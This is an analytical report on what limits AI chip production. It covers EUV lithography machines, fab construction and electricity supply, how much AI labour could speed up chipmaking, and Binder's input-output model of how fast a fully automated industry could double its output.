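Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in an interview in early 2026 that EUV machines will become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He bases this on how many gigawatts of AI data centre one machine can supply with chips. The table shows the calculation for Nvidia's Rubin.

| Step | Assumption | Output of one machine in a year |
|---|---|---|
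| EUV exposures | 75 wafers an hour, 90% of the time | 590,000 |
| Exposures for N3 wafers | 55%, with the rest for memory and N5 wafers | 325,000 |
| N3 wafers | 20 exposures each | 16,000 |
| Rubin processors | 6.4 per wafer | 104,000 |
| Data-centre power | 3.6–4.6 kilowatts per processor | 0.37–0.48 gigawatts |

The first three assumptions are Patel's. The first is also consistent with SemiAnalysis's older estimate for a ten-machine N3 fab, which works out at about 585,000 exposures per machine a year. The 6.4 processors per wafer are calculated from Chiam and colleagues' figures for switching wafers from phone chips to AI chips. The power figure is double the unofficial rating of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per Rubin, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* finds that a data centre draws about twice its chips' rated power.

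Patel's own estimate is 3.5 machines per gigawatt, or 0.29 gigawatts per machine. He counts 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, which together need about 2 million exposures. At 6.4 processors per N3 wafer, each gigawatt corresponds to about 350,000 Rubins, at 2.8 kilowatts each. The two estimates differ mainly in the power assumed per processor, and a range of 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts per machine covers both.

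The number of processors per wafer looks low, since a wafer has room for about 60 dies of this size, enough for 30 Rubins. Defects account for some of the gap, and the central processors and network chips in a Rubin system also use N3 wafers, but SemiAnalysis's published figures don't show how much each contributes. If a gigawatt needed only half as many N3 wafers, it would take 1.45 million exposures instead of 2 million, and Patel's figure would rise to 0.41 gigawatts per machine.

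Whichever figure is right, the price of the machines isn't the obstacle. Patel estimates that 3.5 of them cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they make chips for costs roughly $50 billion.

### EUV machines in 2030

ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 68 a year. Patel expected about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 in 2030. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300, so they would have around 700 by the end of the decade. That would be enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else.

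On current trends, AI would need nearly all of the world's EUV capacity by 2029. Elon Musk estimated in early 2026 that the world was making enough AI chips each year to draw about 20 gigawatts. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by 25% a year, the power drawn by each year's new chips will double annually, reaching 160 gigawatts in 2029. Chipmakers would then have about 600 EUV machines, enough to make roughly 170 gigawatts of chips a year. Phones, computers and ordinary servers also need some of that capacity, so AI could hit the limit in 2028, which fits Patel's forecast.

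Better machines would only delay this a little. ASML is working to raise the power of its EUV light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would let each machine expose more wafers, and it already sells upgrades for machines in use. Patel left these improvements out of his calculation. But while demand doubles every year, a 50% increase in every machine's output would cover only seven months of growth.

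Building more machines takes years because so few suppliers can make the parts. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus the light, about 18 for each machine, and any flaw in their coatings or curvature can spoil the image. At its current rate of production, ASML needs over 1,200 mirrors a year. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people at Zeiss do this work. ASML tests each finished machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it there, which takes many months.

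Patel's forecast for 2030 may already be too cautious. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML expects orders to exceed what it can make in 2027 and 2028, some customers want to reserve machines for 2030, and the company is considering expanding beyond its announced plans. The three or so years left before 2030 could be enough to raise output if Zeiss and the other suppliers start expanding soon.

### Technicians and electricity

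Skilled labour is harder to measure than machines or floor space. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has warned that a new chipmaker needs the engineering, science and "artistry" of TSMC as well as a building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab*. Established firms can move experienced staff to a new site, though each transfer takes them away from an existing one. At suppliers such as Zeiss, where the whole specialist workforce is small, training could easily take longer than putting up a building. (How far AI could replace such expertise is the subject of the next section.)

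Electricity is the other candidate for the main limit in 2030. In January 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By July, AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Data centres take much less time to build than fabs. Most take less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. If chip production doubled from Musk's estimate, the chips made that year would need about 40 gigawatts. Electricity therefore probably won't be the tightest constraint in 2027, although individual sites may wait a long time for a grid connection.

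By 2029, the same trend would require 160 gigawatts of new supply in one year, about a third of average electricity use in the United States. Patel is confident that power can keep up because power equipment is far simpler than an EUV machine. He may be right about the equipment, but power stations also need permits, fuel and transmission lines, and he acknowledges that the United States struggled to raise annual growth in its electricity supply from zero to 2%. EUV machines seem moderately more likely than power to be the limit in 2030.

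### Why suppliers don't build ahead

None of these limits is purely technical, since ASML and the chipmakers could have started expanding earlier. They held back because a half-empty fab costs nearly as much as a full one. The capital cost of an N2 fab, spread over five years of full production, is about $10,000 per wafer. At half capacity it doubles to $20,000, which leaves only $10,000 of a $30,000 wafer price for materials, labour, research and profit, and even less when a glut pushes prices down.

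Memory makers stopped building new fabs in 2023, when they were losing money, and that is one reason they have no spare clean rooms now. TSMC was also cautious. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues.

Companies further up the supply chain plan more cautiously. Nvidia plans for slightly fewer chips than AI developers want, and its suppliers plan for fewer still, in some cases half as many, according to Patel. When Google asked TSMC for much more capacity in late 2025, it was reportedly offered only 5–10% more for 2026. Once a supplier at the far end of the chain is convinced of the demand, it still needs several more years to build the capacity.

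Firm orders are the usual remedy, because they move the risk to the buyer. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that long-term commitments from chip buyers are now leading chipmakers to build faster. The offers to finance SK Hynix's production lines would have the same effect. TSMC told investors in July that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電再次上調全年資本支出 強調配息會穩定增長*. Chips can still be in short supply, because TSMC was referring to the fabs it has decided to build, and customers want more chips than those fabs can make.

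### Terafab

Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are building their own chip complex in Texas, called Terafab, rather than waiting for suppliers. It is meant to make processors and memory and package them on one site. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports that Musk said he needs 100 to 200 gigawatts of chips a year on Earth and about a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year in space, but gave no production date when he announced the project.

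The project under construction is much smaller. Its first phase will cost $16.8 billion and create at least 3,000 jobs, while the planning documents allow for up to four phases and $55 billion to $119 billion, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*. NTN24 dates the start of work to October 2026, but OKDiario's *Elon Musk empieza a construir la fábrica de chips más grande* dates it to 6 August and reports that crews are working on the foundations.

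If the whole $16.8 billion went into N2-class capacity at the industry's usual cost, it would pay for capacity of about 29,000 wafers a month. OKDiario gives the eventual goal as a million wafers a month. On Patel's figures for Rubin, that many wafers, divided between logic and memory, would make about 52 gigawatts of chips a year, well short of a terawatt. A terawatt would take 3,500 EUV machines, or 50 years of ASML's current output.

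Terafab's backers also have to find someone who can run it. Intel joined the project in April, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the space, though Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any fab it uses. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* reports that gas generators on the site will supply its power, so it may avoid a wait for the grid. Still, if the fab takes the three to five years that Wei considers normal, starting in August 2026 would mean full production between 2029 and 2031.

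## How much faster could AI labour build and run fabs?

AI that could do all of a chip company's office work might bring a new fab to full production in about two years, instead of the usual three to five. Chips would arrive sooner, but capacity would keep growing faster only if suppliers also built more chipmaking machines every year.

An engineer who develops AI models for one of Samsung's American fabs has analysed in detail what would happen if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed. He thinks chipmaking capacity would grow only 20–30% faster over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots arrived as well. For leading-edge capacity, that means growth of 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14%.

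| Growth a year | Capacity after 3 years | Capacity after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (industry forecast) | 1.5x | 3.7x |
| 16.8% (engineer, low) | 1.6x | 4.7x |
| 18.2% (engineer, high) | 1.7x | 5.3x |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 8x | 1,024x |

After three years, the engineer's faster rates would add 8–11% to capacity. The ten-year figures go well beyond anything he claims. He calls the 20–30% a guess based on his experience, and he is 70–80% confident in his account of what holds fabs back.

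His horizon is also shorter than the time it takes to get a new fab fully running. If a fab takes three to five years to reach full production, almost all the capacity due in the next three years is already under construction. AI could only speed up those projects or increase output from existing fabs, so 20–30% is a reasonable, perhaps generous, guess for that period. It is a poor guide to later years, when fabs planned with AI's help would start to open.

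### Why the engineer expects so little

The engineer says chipmakers wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. Assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. He puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a year, which fits its latest quarterly sales (equivalent to 68 a year), though in one place he mistakenly writes 65 a quarter. He doubts that AI could raise output quickly, because ASML's suppliers would still have to grind the optics and test the parts.

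A new fab also has to raise its yield through repeated wafer runs, which has usually taken one to two years on leading-edge nodes. Some defects only appear once the fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. AI could analyse each batch much faster, but the engineer doesn't think it could predict the results without running the wafers.

Some waiting is unavoidable. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults that develop slowly. But these delays are short compared with three to five years, and builders can work on other parts of the site while concrete hardens.

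He also expects little from robots inside a fab. Purpose-built machines already move and process the wafers, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. A humanoid robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%. He considers the shortage of technicians a training problem, because entry-level courses take only 8 to 10 weeks and AI could help teach them.

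In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled workers will limit the growth of AI chip manufacturing over the next decade. Their upper limit is very high, though. They think it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone could supply more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034, which is over a million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do in a year.

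The disagreement may be about different kinds of worker. A fab can train a technician in months, but the specialists who make EUV mirrors at Zeiss probably need years of training. If expertise like theirs is the bottleneck, AI that could supply or teach it would help more than the engineer expects.

### Which steps could go faster?

The table's usual times for machines and yield come from the engineer, and the construction time comes from TSMC's C.C. Wei. The last column is a rough judgement of what today's building and manufacturing methods would allow if AI did the office work instantly.

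| Step | Usual time | Decisions and office work | Physical work | Rough minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab design | Varies | Layouts, drawings, orders for parts | Site surveys | Weeks |
| Permits | Varies | Applications and official reviews | Environmental measurements | Depends on governments |
| Construction | 2–3 years, including installation | Scheduling, late changes to plans | Concrete, steel, pipework, clean room | 12 months |
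| Making an EUV machine | 12–18 months' wait | The queue, suppliers' decisions to expand | Making parts, 4–5 months of assembly | 4–5 months once parts are ready |
| Installing it | 3–4 months | Planning the order of work | Moving, connecting, calibrating | 3–4 months |
| Raising the yield | 1–2 years | Analysing defects, choosing settings | Wafer runs of about 3 months each | 5–9 months |

The minimum for yield assumes that engineers now spend a month on analysis after each three-month run, so one to two years covers three to six rounds. Instant analysis would cut the total time to 9 to 18 months. If AI also learned enough from each run to halve the number of rounds, the total would fall to 5 to 9 months.

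Construction, installation and yield then add up to 20 to 25 months, if the permits are in place and the machines arrive on time. This is close to what the industry used to achieve. *GATE* cites a study of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, in which the time from the start of construction to first production was between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. However, many of those fabs were simpler, and the study didn't count any time after first production. Recent estimates for a whole project are longer, at three to five years in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and four to five in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

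TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows that much of the wait for a new fab can come after the building is finished. The building was complete by January 2026, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but volume production isn't due until the second half of 2027. That leaves at least 18 months for installing machines and getting the process to work, which halving the construction time wouldn't shorten.

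Even so, current schedules aren't at the physical limit. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said three times that there were no shortcuts to building a fab, but he also described bringing clean rooms and equipment forward because of strong demand for AI chips.

Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* finds that higher spending could also speed up the process of getting a finished chip design into mass production on an existing node, though design firms would probably have to spend more than currently makes commercial sense. The extra cost of going faster could rise steeply. *GATE* assumes that it grows with the square of the speed of expansion for ordinary capital and with the third to fifth power for AI computing, but nobody has measured these exponents. Under these assumptions, expanding twice as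 fast would multiply the extra cost by 4 for an ordinary factory and by 8 to 32 for the chip supply chain.

### Opening sooner and growing faster

Shortening the construction lag has a limited effect on long-run growth. Suppose every fab opened two years sooner, while the number of new fabs kept rising 14% a year. Once the early fabs had opened, capacity would be 30% higher at any given date than it would otherwise have been (1.14² = 1.30), but it would go back to growing 14% a year.

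Faster growth needs more machines. If each machine's output stays the same, then:

growth in capacity = new machines each year / machines already in use

Dylan Patel forecasts that chipmakers will have about 700 EUV machines by the end of the decade and that ASML will be making about 100 a year. The number of machines would then be growing by 14% a year, which happens to match the industry forecast for leading-edge wafers. Growth at the engineer's upper figure of 18.2% would take 127 machines a year. At 200 a year, growth would start at 29%, but ASML would have to keep raising its output to maintain that rate. Better machines would help, but newer nodes that need more exposures per wafer would offset some of the gain.

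AI labour would therefore contribute most to long-run growth by working at ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers. Robots might also be more useful at these companies and on building sites than as fab technicians, the job the engineer mostly considers.

### Fast factories in the past

Tesla says it took 168 working days, or about eight months, to go from permits to a finished car factory in Shanghai in 2019. So Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is right that determined builders can finish very ambitious factories in under a year.

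But Tesla was repeating a production line it already ran in California, with equipment that many firms could supply. Unlike a car factory, a fab needs air with fewer than a hundred half-micron particles per cubic foot. Workers can fix a badly fitted car door, but they can't repair a faulty layer in the middle of a chip.

Elon Musk's plans for a fab are much slower. He wants Terafab to start producing chips around 2029 and increase output after that, according to the research firm TrendForce. Even if construction starts in August 2026, the first chips would take at least two years and four months. Wei, whose company TSMC would compete with Terafab, thinks it will take "quite long", according to KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*.

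The Second World War is a better precedent for expanding a whole industry. American production of military aircraft rose about fivefold between 1941 and 1944, or roughly 70% a year. Shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about eight months to about six weeks. The government paid for many of the plants and guaranteed to buy their output. Chip buyers could offer a similar guarantee by placing firm orders.

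Much of that growth came from converting existing factories and workers. Car makers, for example, could learn to build aircraft. The closest equivalent in chips is TSMC's conversion of N5 production lines to N3, which yields more of the scarcer N3 wafers but fewer N5 wafers, and adds no EUV machines. Shipbuilders also got faster by building thousands of copies of one design, while ASML makes fewer than a hundred EUV machines a year and so has less chance to learn by repetition.

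### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Forethought is much more optimistic about what AI could do before robots replace manual workers. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could watch what they do, give advice as they work and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output across the economy about tenfold, as the product of three gains:

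- Workers could become about twice as productive. The best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better organisation could triple output, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- The number of manual workers could double as people whose office jobs AI had taken moved into physical work.

These factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Forethought describes the analysis as rough and doesn't say when the gain would arrive. If the gain took ten years and came on top of 14% annual growth, output would rise 37-fold over the decade, or 44% a year.

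Inside a leading-edge fab, most of this gain would disappear. Machines account for most of a fab's cost, so extra workers have little to work with unless the fab also buys more machines. Suppose labour is 10% of the cost. A standard economic approximation raises the increase in labour to the power of its share of cost:

4^0.1 = 1.15

Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, would then raise output by only 15%. The gain may be even smaller in a fab that already runs its machines day and night.

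Better organisation has limits too, and TSMC is already the top firm that others would copy. If a fab has a yield of 75% and its machines run 90% of the time, perfect yield and no downtime would raise its output by 48% (1/0.75 × 1/0.9 = 1.48). With the extra labour, the one-time gain would be about 1.7-fold, not tenfold. Faster machine settings could add something, and a fab with a low yield would have much more to gain.

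Forethought's factors apply better to construction and machine-building, because people do more of the work there. If Zeiss had twice as many mirror specialists and each did twice as much, it could in principle make four times as many mirrors. But it would also need more polishing and coating equipment, and former office workers would need a long time to learn the job, even with excellent AI instruction.

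### What AI has achieved in fabs so far

The largest gains have come in steps that involve only computing. When a chip designer moves to a new node, engineers have to redraw thousands of small standard circuits to fit the node's rules. This used to take eight engineers ten months, and Nvidia claims that one of its processors can now do it overnight (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*). Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says AI is still far from designing a whole processor by itself.

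Computational lithography calculates how to distort the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly. The software firm Synopsys has made this calculation 15 times faster by running it on Nvidia's H100 and expects a speedup of up to 20 times on the B200, according to Futurum Group's *Can Synopsys and NVIDIA Redefine Chip Design Timelines with 30x Speed Gains?*. These are the vendors' own figures. Much of the gain comes from moving the calculation to faster chips, so it isn't a good measure of what AI can do. The speedup shortens the work before production starts but doesn't reduce the months that wafers spend in the fab.

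TSMC also uses Nvidia's chips to schedule production, and the two companies say this has improved productivity, though DataCenterNews reports no figure. They also use AI to classify defects in images of wafers, which helps engineers catch problems before more wafers are ruined. According to IT Brief, TSMC is exploring a digital model of a fab, called FabTwin, for testing where to put machines before installing them. That could prevent some mistakes during installation.

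The best available figure for a whole fab comes from Wei, who told investors in January 2026 that AI had improved productivity in TSMC's fabs by "1% or 2%". He was speaking loosely and didn't say how TSMC measured the gain or over what period. Even a gain this small is valuable to TSMC. Its annual revenue is $122 billion, so selling 1–2% more output at the same prices would bring in another $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion.

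The gain is so small partly because fabs had already automated the obvious tasks. TSMC's annual report for 2024 says these include dispatching wafers, tuning and diagnosing machines, process control and quality inspection. Future AI could gain more than 1–2%, especially by finding the causes of defects, but it would be improving factories that engineers have been optimising for decades.

### What would change the engineer's mind

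The engineer lists five developments that would make him expect much faster growth. One is simulation good enough to predict yield without running wafers. He considers this implausible because thousands of steps interact, but even simulation that removed only half of the test runs would bring the yield ramp close to the minimum in the table.

Another is ASML going from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would take growth of 75% a year. ASML shipped 48 in 2025, according to *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, a secondary source. Its current rate is 68, an increase of about 40% in a year without anything like the AI he imagines. If ASML kept growing that fast, it would pass 200 in a little over three years. Patel expects only about 100 in 2030 because ASML's suppliers expand so slowly, so orders and hiring at Zeiss,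 one of those suppliers, are a useful early sign.

A new way of printing chips without EUV would remove the limit if manufacturers could quickly build many of the new machines. The engineer would also change his mind if AI found a way to bring concrete to full strength in hours. That is a weaker reason to change his mind, because it would save at most a few weeks on each part of the building, and road crews already use cements that harden that quickly.

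Finally, he would like to see examples from other industries, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals, where automation eliminated repeated physical testing. Aerospace is a partial example, because simulation lets aircraft makers test far fewer wing designs in wind tunnels, but they still fly prototypes before delivering aircraft to airlines.

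## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

With today's production methods, a fully automated industry could probably double its output every one to two years if it reinvested nearly all of it. Leading-edge chip capacity now takes about five years to double.

Industry grows slowly now partly because machines can't make workers. A country that suddenly doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do.) Under full automation, factories could also make the robots and computers that staff the next factories. Owners could then reinvest much more, and growth would depend on how quickly the mines,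 factories, machines and robots could together build a copy of themselves.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself. He therefore estimates what would follow from full automation, without predicting whether it will happen. Vasco Grilo made a similar point when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood".

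### Forethought's rough estimates

Forethought starts by comparing the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought writes "billions", evidently by mistake.) At that rate, manufacturing takes 2.1 years to add as much value as its capital is worth. The doubling time should be somewhat shorter, because new capital would start producing too. Growth of 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, doubles output in 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

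Forethought then makes several corrections to this calculation. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores labour, which is roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But robots would probably cost less than people, and automated factories could run day and night. Forethought thinks the longer hours would outweigh the labour costs. It also expects superhuman management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to a year or less. The correction for management is the least certain, and without it the estimate stays between one and two years.

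Forethought also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

But that $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every two years, the number of factories must double too, and each factory must pay for itself in two years instead of ten, which raises that part of the robot's cost fivefold. Even if the factory accounted for the whole $100,000, the robot would then cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years, so a two-year doubling looks roughly affordable.

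Rushing construction would add to the cost too. Forethought first estimates a doubling time of one to two years, then lowers it to about one year or less because half of a robot's cost today may be human office work. It gives this estimate less weight than the one from manufacturing, and its appendix concludes more loosely that early doublings would take "a few years".

### What each industry needs from the others

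Both estimates treat industry as a single block, but a robot factory needs machine tools, which need steel, which needs ore and electricity. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) follows these connections with input-output tables, the government's accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The model covers 398 American industries and uses three sets of figures:

- A is what each industry uses up, such as the cents of electricity in a dollar of aluminium.
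- K is the equipment and buildings each industry holds for every dollar of yearly output.
- D is how much of that capital wears out in a year. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value and buildings lose 2–4%.

If x is the list of every industry's output and nobody consumes anything, all output has to go to one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The terms on the right are materials used up, replacements for worn-out capital, and new capital for an economy growing at rate g. Rearranging gives:

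(I − A − D)⁻¹ K x = (1/g) x

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number one. A mix of industries x that satisfies this equation is called an eigenvector, and 1/g is its eigenvalue. Only one mix has a positive output in every industry, and it has the largest eigenvalue. The g for that mix is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it. It is the fastest steady rate at which the economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

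An invented economy with only two industries shows how this works.

| | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up per $1 of output | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Machines held per $1 of yearly output | $0.80 | $0.75 |
| Machines wearing out each year | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the machine industry produces $100 of machines a year. It uses $50 of materials, so the materials industry has to produce $62.50, of which it uses $12.50 itself. Together the two industries hold $125 of machines ($50 for materials and $75 for machines). Replacing the worn-out ones takes $12.50, which leaves $87.50 of new machines:

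g = 87.50 / 125 = 0.70

At a growth rate of 70% a year, output doubles in 0.693/0.70 years, or about 12 months. The matrix equation gives the same answer, with a largest eigenvalue of 1.43, or 1/0.70. If people took half the surplus for themselves, growth would fall to 35% a year and output would take two years to double.

### Results for the real economy

How fast industry could double depends heavily on how many hours factories run, because a machine that runs twice as long produces twice as much. Binder uses survey data on plant hours to compare several cases. "Emergency" use means running every plant around the clock, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance. The last column assumes that plants never stop, which is impossible, though robots might get closer to it than people can. The growth rates are continuously compounded.

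| Growth rate a year | Current use | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| After paying for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| After higher mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| After construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| After people consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If none of its output went to consumption, a fully automated industry would double its output in about 18 months at current rates of capacity use, about 14 months at emergency rates, and nine months if it ran nonstop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two.

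Robots and computing make little difference at the prices Binder assumes. At $30 an hour, a robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year, and he puts the cost of its body at $30,000. He also assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, a published central estimate whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker took ten times as much computing to replace, growth at emergency use would be 0.46 instead of 0.79. Binder's August article says that a tenfold increase in cost wouldn't affect growth significantly, but that is hard to square with a doubling time that rises from 11 months to 18. (Whether anyone could make enough robots and chips is a separate question.)

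The economy in these calculations is also very different from today's. Construction rises from 5% of output to 20%, machinery rises from 1% to 17%, and most consumer goods and services disappear. The doubling times don't include the years it would take to rebuild industry this way.

For the last row, Binder uses the standard economic model of how much a society should save:

growth = (von Neumann rate − discount rate) / η

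The discount rate measures how much less people value the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. His results match a discount rate of 10% a year and an η of 1.5. For example, (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.57. A 10% discount rate is high, but it might suit a world where catastrophe seemed quite possible.

Competition could push reinvestment up. A country that reinvested all its output and grew at a rate of 0.8 a year would, after two years, produce 2.2 times as much as an otherwise identical country that reinvested only half. Binder therefore considers reinvesting half of output a cautious assumption, which gives a doubling time of 20 months.

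### How much waiting costs

A half-built factory produces nothing, and this costs more in an economy that is growing quickly. With only one kind of capital, the effect of a construction lag of τ years is:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

Here a is the growth rate with no lag. The machines that start work today come from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was e^(−gτ) times its current size. Because g appears on both sides, solving for it takes some trial and error. If a is 0.8 and the lag is half a year, the equation is g = 0.8 × e^(−0.5g), and g is about 0.59.

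| Lag | Growth if a = 0.8 (doubling time) | Growth if a = 1.6 (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 (10 months) | 1.60 (5 months) |
| 6 months | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.98 (8 months) |
| 1 year | 0.49 (17 months) | 0.75 (11 months) |
| 2 years | 0.38 (22 months) | 0.54 (15 months) |

Better machines speed up growth less when construction is slow. Doubling *a* doubles the growth rate if there is no construction lag, but raises it by only 44% if the lag is two years.

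The relevant lag is the average wait, which is about half the construction time because builders buy materials throughout construction. Binder assumes six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build, so six months is the average wait for the faster ones today. He thinks robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months, which would make his assumption cautious.

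If spending on a fab is spread evenly over three to five years of construction, the average delay between spending and completion is about two years. Even if all investment in the economy had a two-year delay, an economy that would otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year would double its output in 22 months. Slow construction alone therefore doesn't rule out fast growth, as long as suppliers can keep starting more projects each year.

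Binder's full model gives nearly the same answer as this equation. A six-month lag on all capital lowers the growth rate in his model from 0.79 to 0.58, and the equation gives 0.59.

### How reliable are the inputs?

The tables date from 2017 and record dollars instead of tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Using dollars doesn't by itself bias the growth rate. If steel cost twice as much, every figure involving steel would change, but the changes would cancel out in the eigenvalue. The problem is that each industry lumps together different products. For example, the tables have one entry for semiconductors, so they don't separate leading-edge chips from simple ones that older factories make easily.

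The capital figures are even coarser. They cover only about 70 broad groups, and Binder gives every industry the average for its group. Binder therefore assigns chip fabs the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry, although fabs need unusually expensive equipment.

Binder also measures capital after depreciation. An old press that works as well as a new one counts for less than it would cost to replace, so the tables may understate the capital a new factory needs. If new machines in the two-industry example cost 50% more than the recorded value of the existing ones, and spending on replacements stayed the same, growth would fall from 0.70 to 0.47 (87.50/187.50). The error would make Binder's growth rates too high, though it could be smaller than in this example because some old machines do produce less.

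Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however many hours they run, but this assumption matters less. If wear rose in proportion to use, growth would be 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency use and 9 points lower if machines never stopped.

Binder's comparison of 18 rich countries is a useful check on the overall result. It repeats the free-labour calculation using a simpler model with 45 industries, and gives broadly similar rates after excluding implausible results for Ireland and the United Kingdom. Using less detail lowers the United States rate from 0.61 to 0.54, or by about a tenth. But the countries keep their accounts using similar methods, so a shared error in measuring capital could affect every result.

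Binder says Anthropic's Claude models helped with every aspect of the series, and that the appendices "were written with heavy AI assistance". The appendices contain much of the reasoning about data and resources, including the estimates for each metal. The less familiar figures are worth checking before anyone relies on them, though AI assistance doesn't make them wrong.

### Minerals and fuel

Metals would probably slow growth only slightly. Miners have reserves of 190 billion tonnes of iron ore and extract 2.5 billion tonnes a year. The worst ores contain about half as much iron as the best, so even mining ten times as much would raise the capital needed per tonne by at most 40%.

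Copper is harder to scale up. The average ore grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today, and the cost of mining is roughly inversely proportional to the grade, because miners have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would have to use ore with 0.25% copper, which would double the capital needed per tonne. At ten times today's size, the grade would be 0.15% and the capital per tonne 3.3 times as high as today.

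When rock contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains of ore, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could avoid much of this by switching to aluminium, which is plentiful and already carries the current in most overhead power lines. Binder calculates that declining ore grades would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

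Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion are left. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and making it five times as large would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in 28 months. Gas could support growth to about eight or ten times today's size, and coal could support far more, but burning that much of either would do enormous damage to the climate.

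The headline rates don't fully account for giving up fossil fuels. To allow for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, Binder doubles the capital that mining needs, which lowers growth at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.70. But when he models a fully electric economy directly, growth falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, both at costs projected for 2030. The solar figure is still optimistic, because four hours of batteries can't keep a factory running all night.

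Applying the same construction lags to these rates gives a growth rate of about 0.40 to 0.44 per year, or a doubling time of 1.6 to 1.7 years. An industry that burned no fossil fuels would therefore take longer to double than the headline figure of 1.2 years. Binder accepts this in the August article and puts the doubling time of such an economy closer to two years than one.

### Different ways of making the same things

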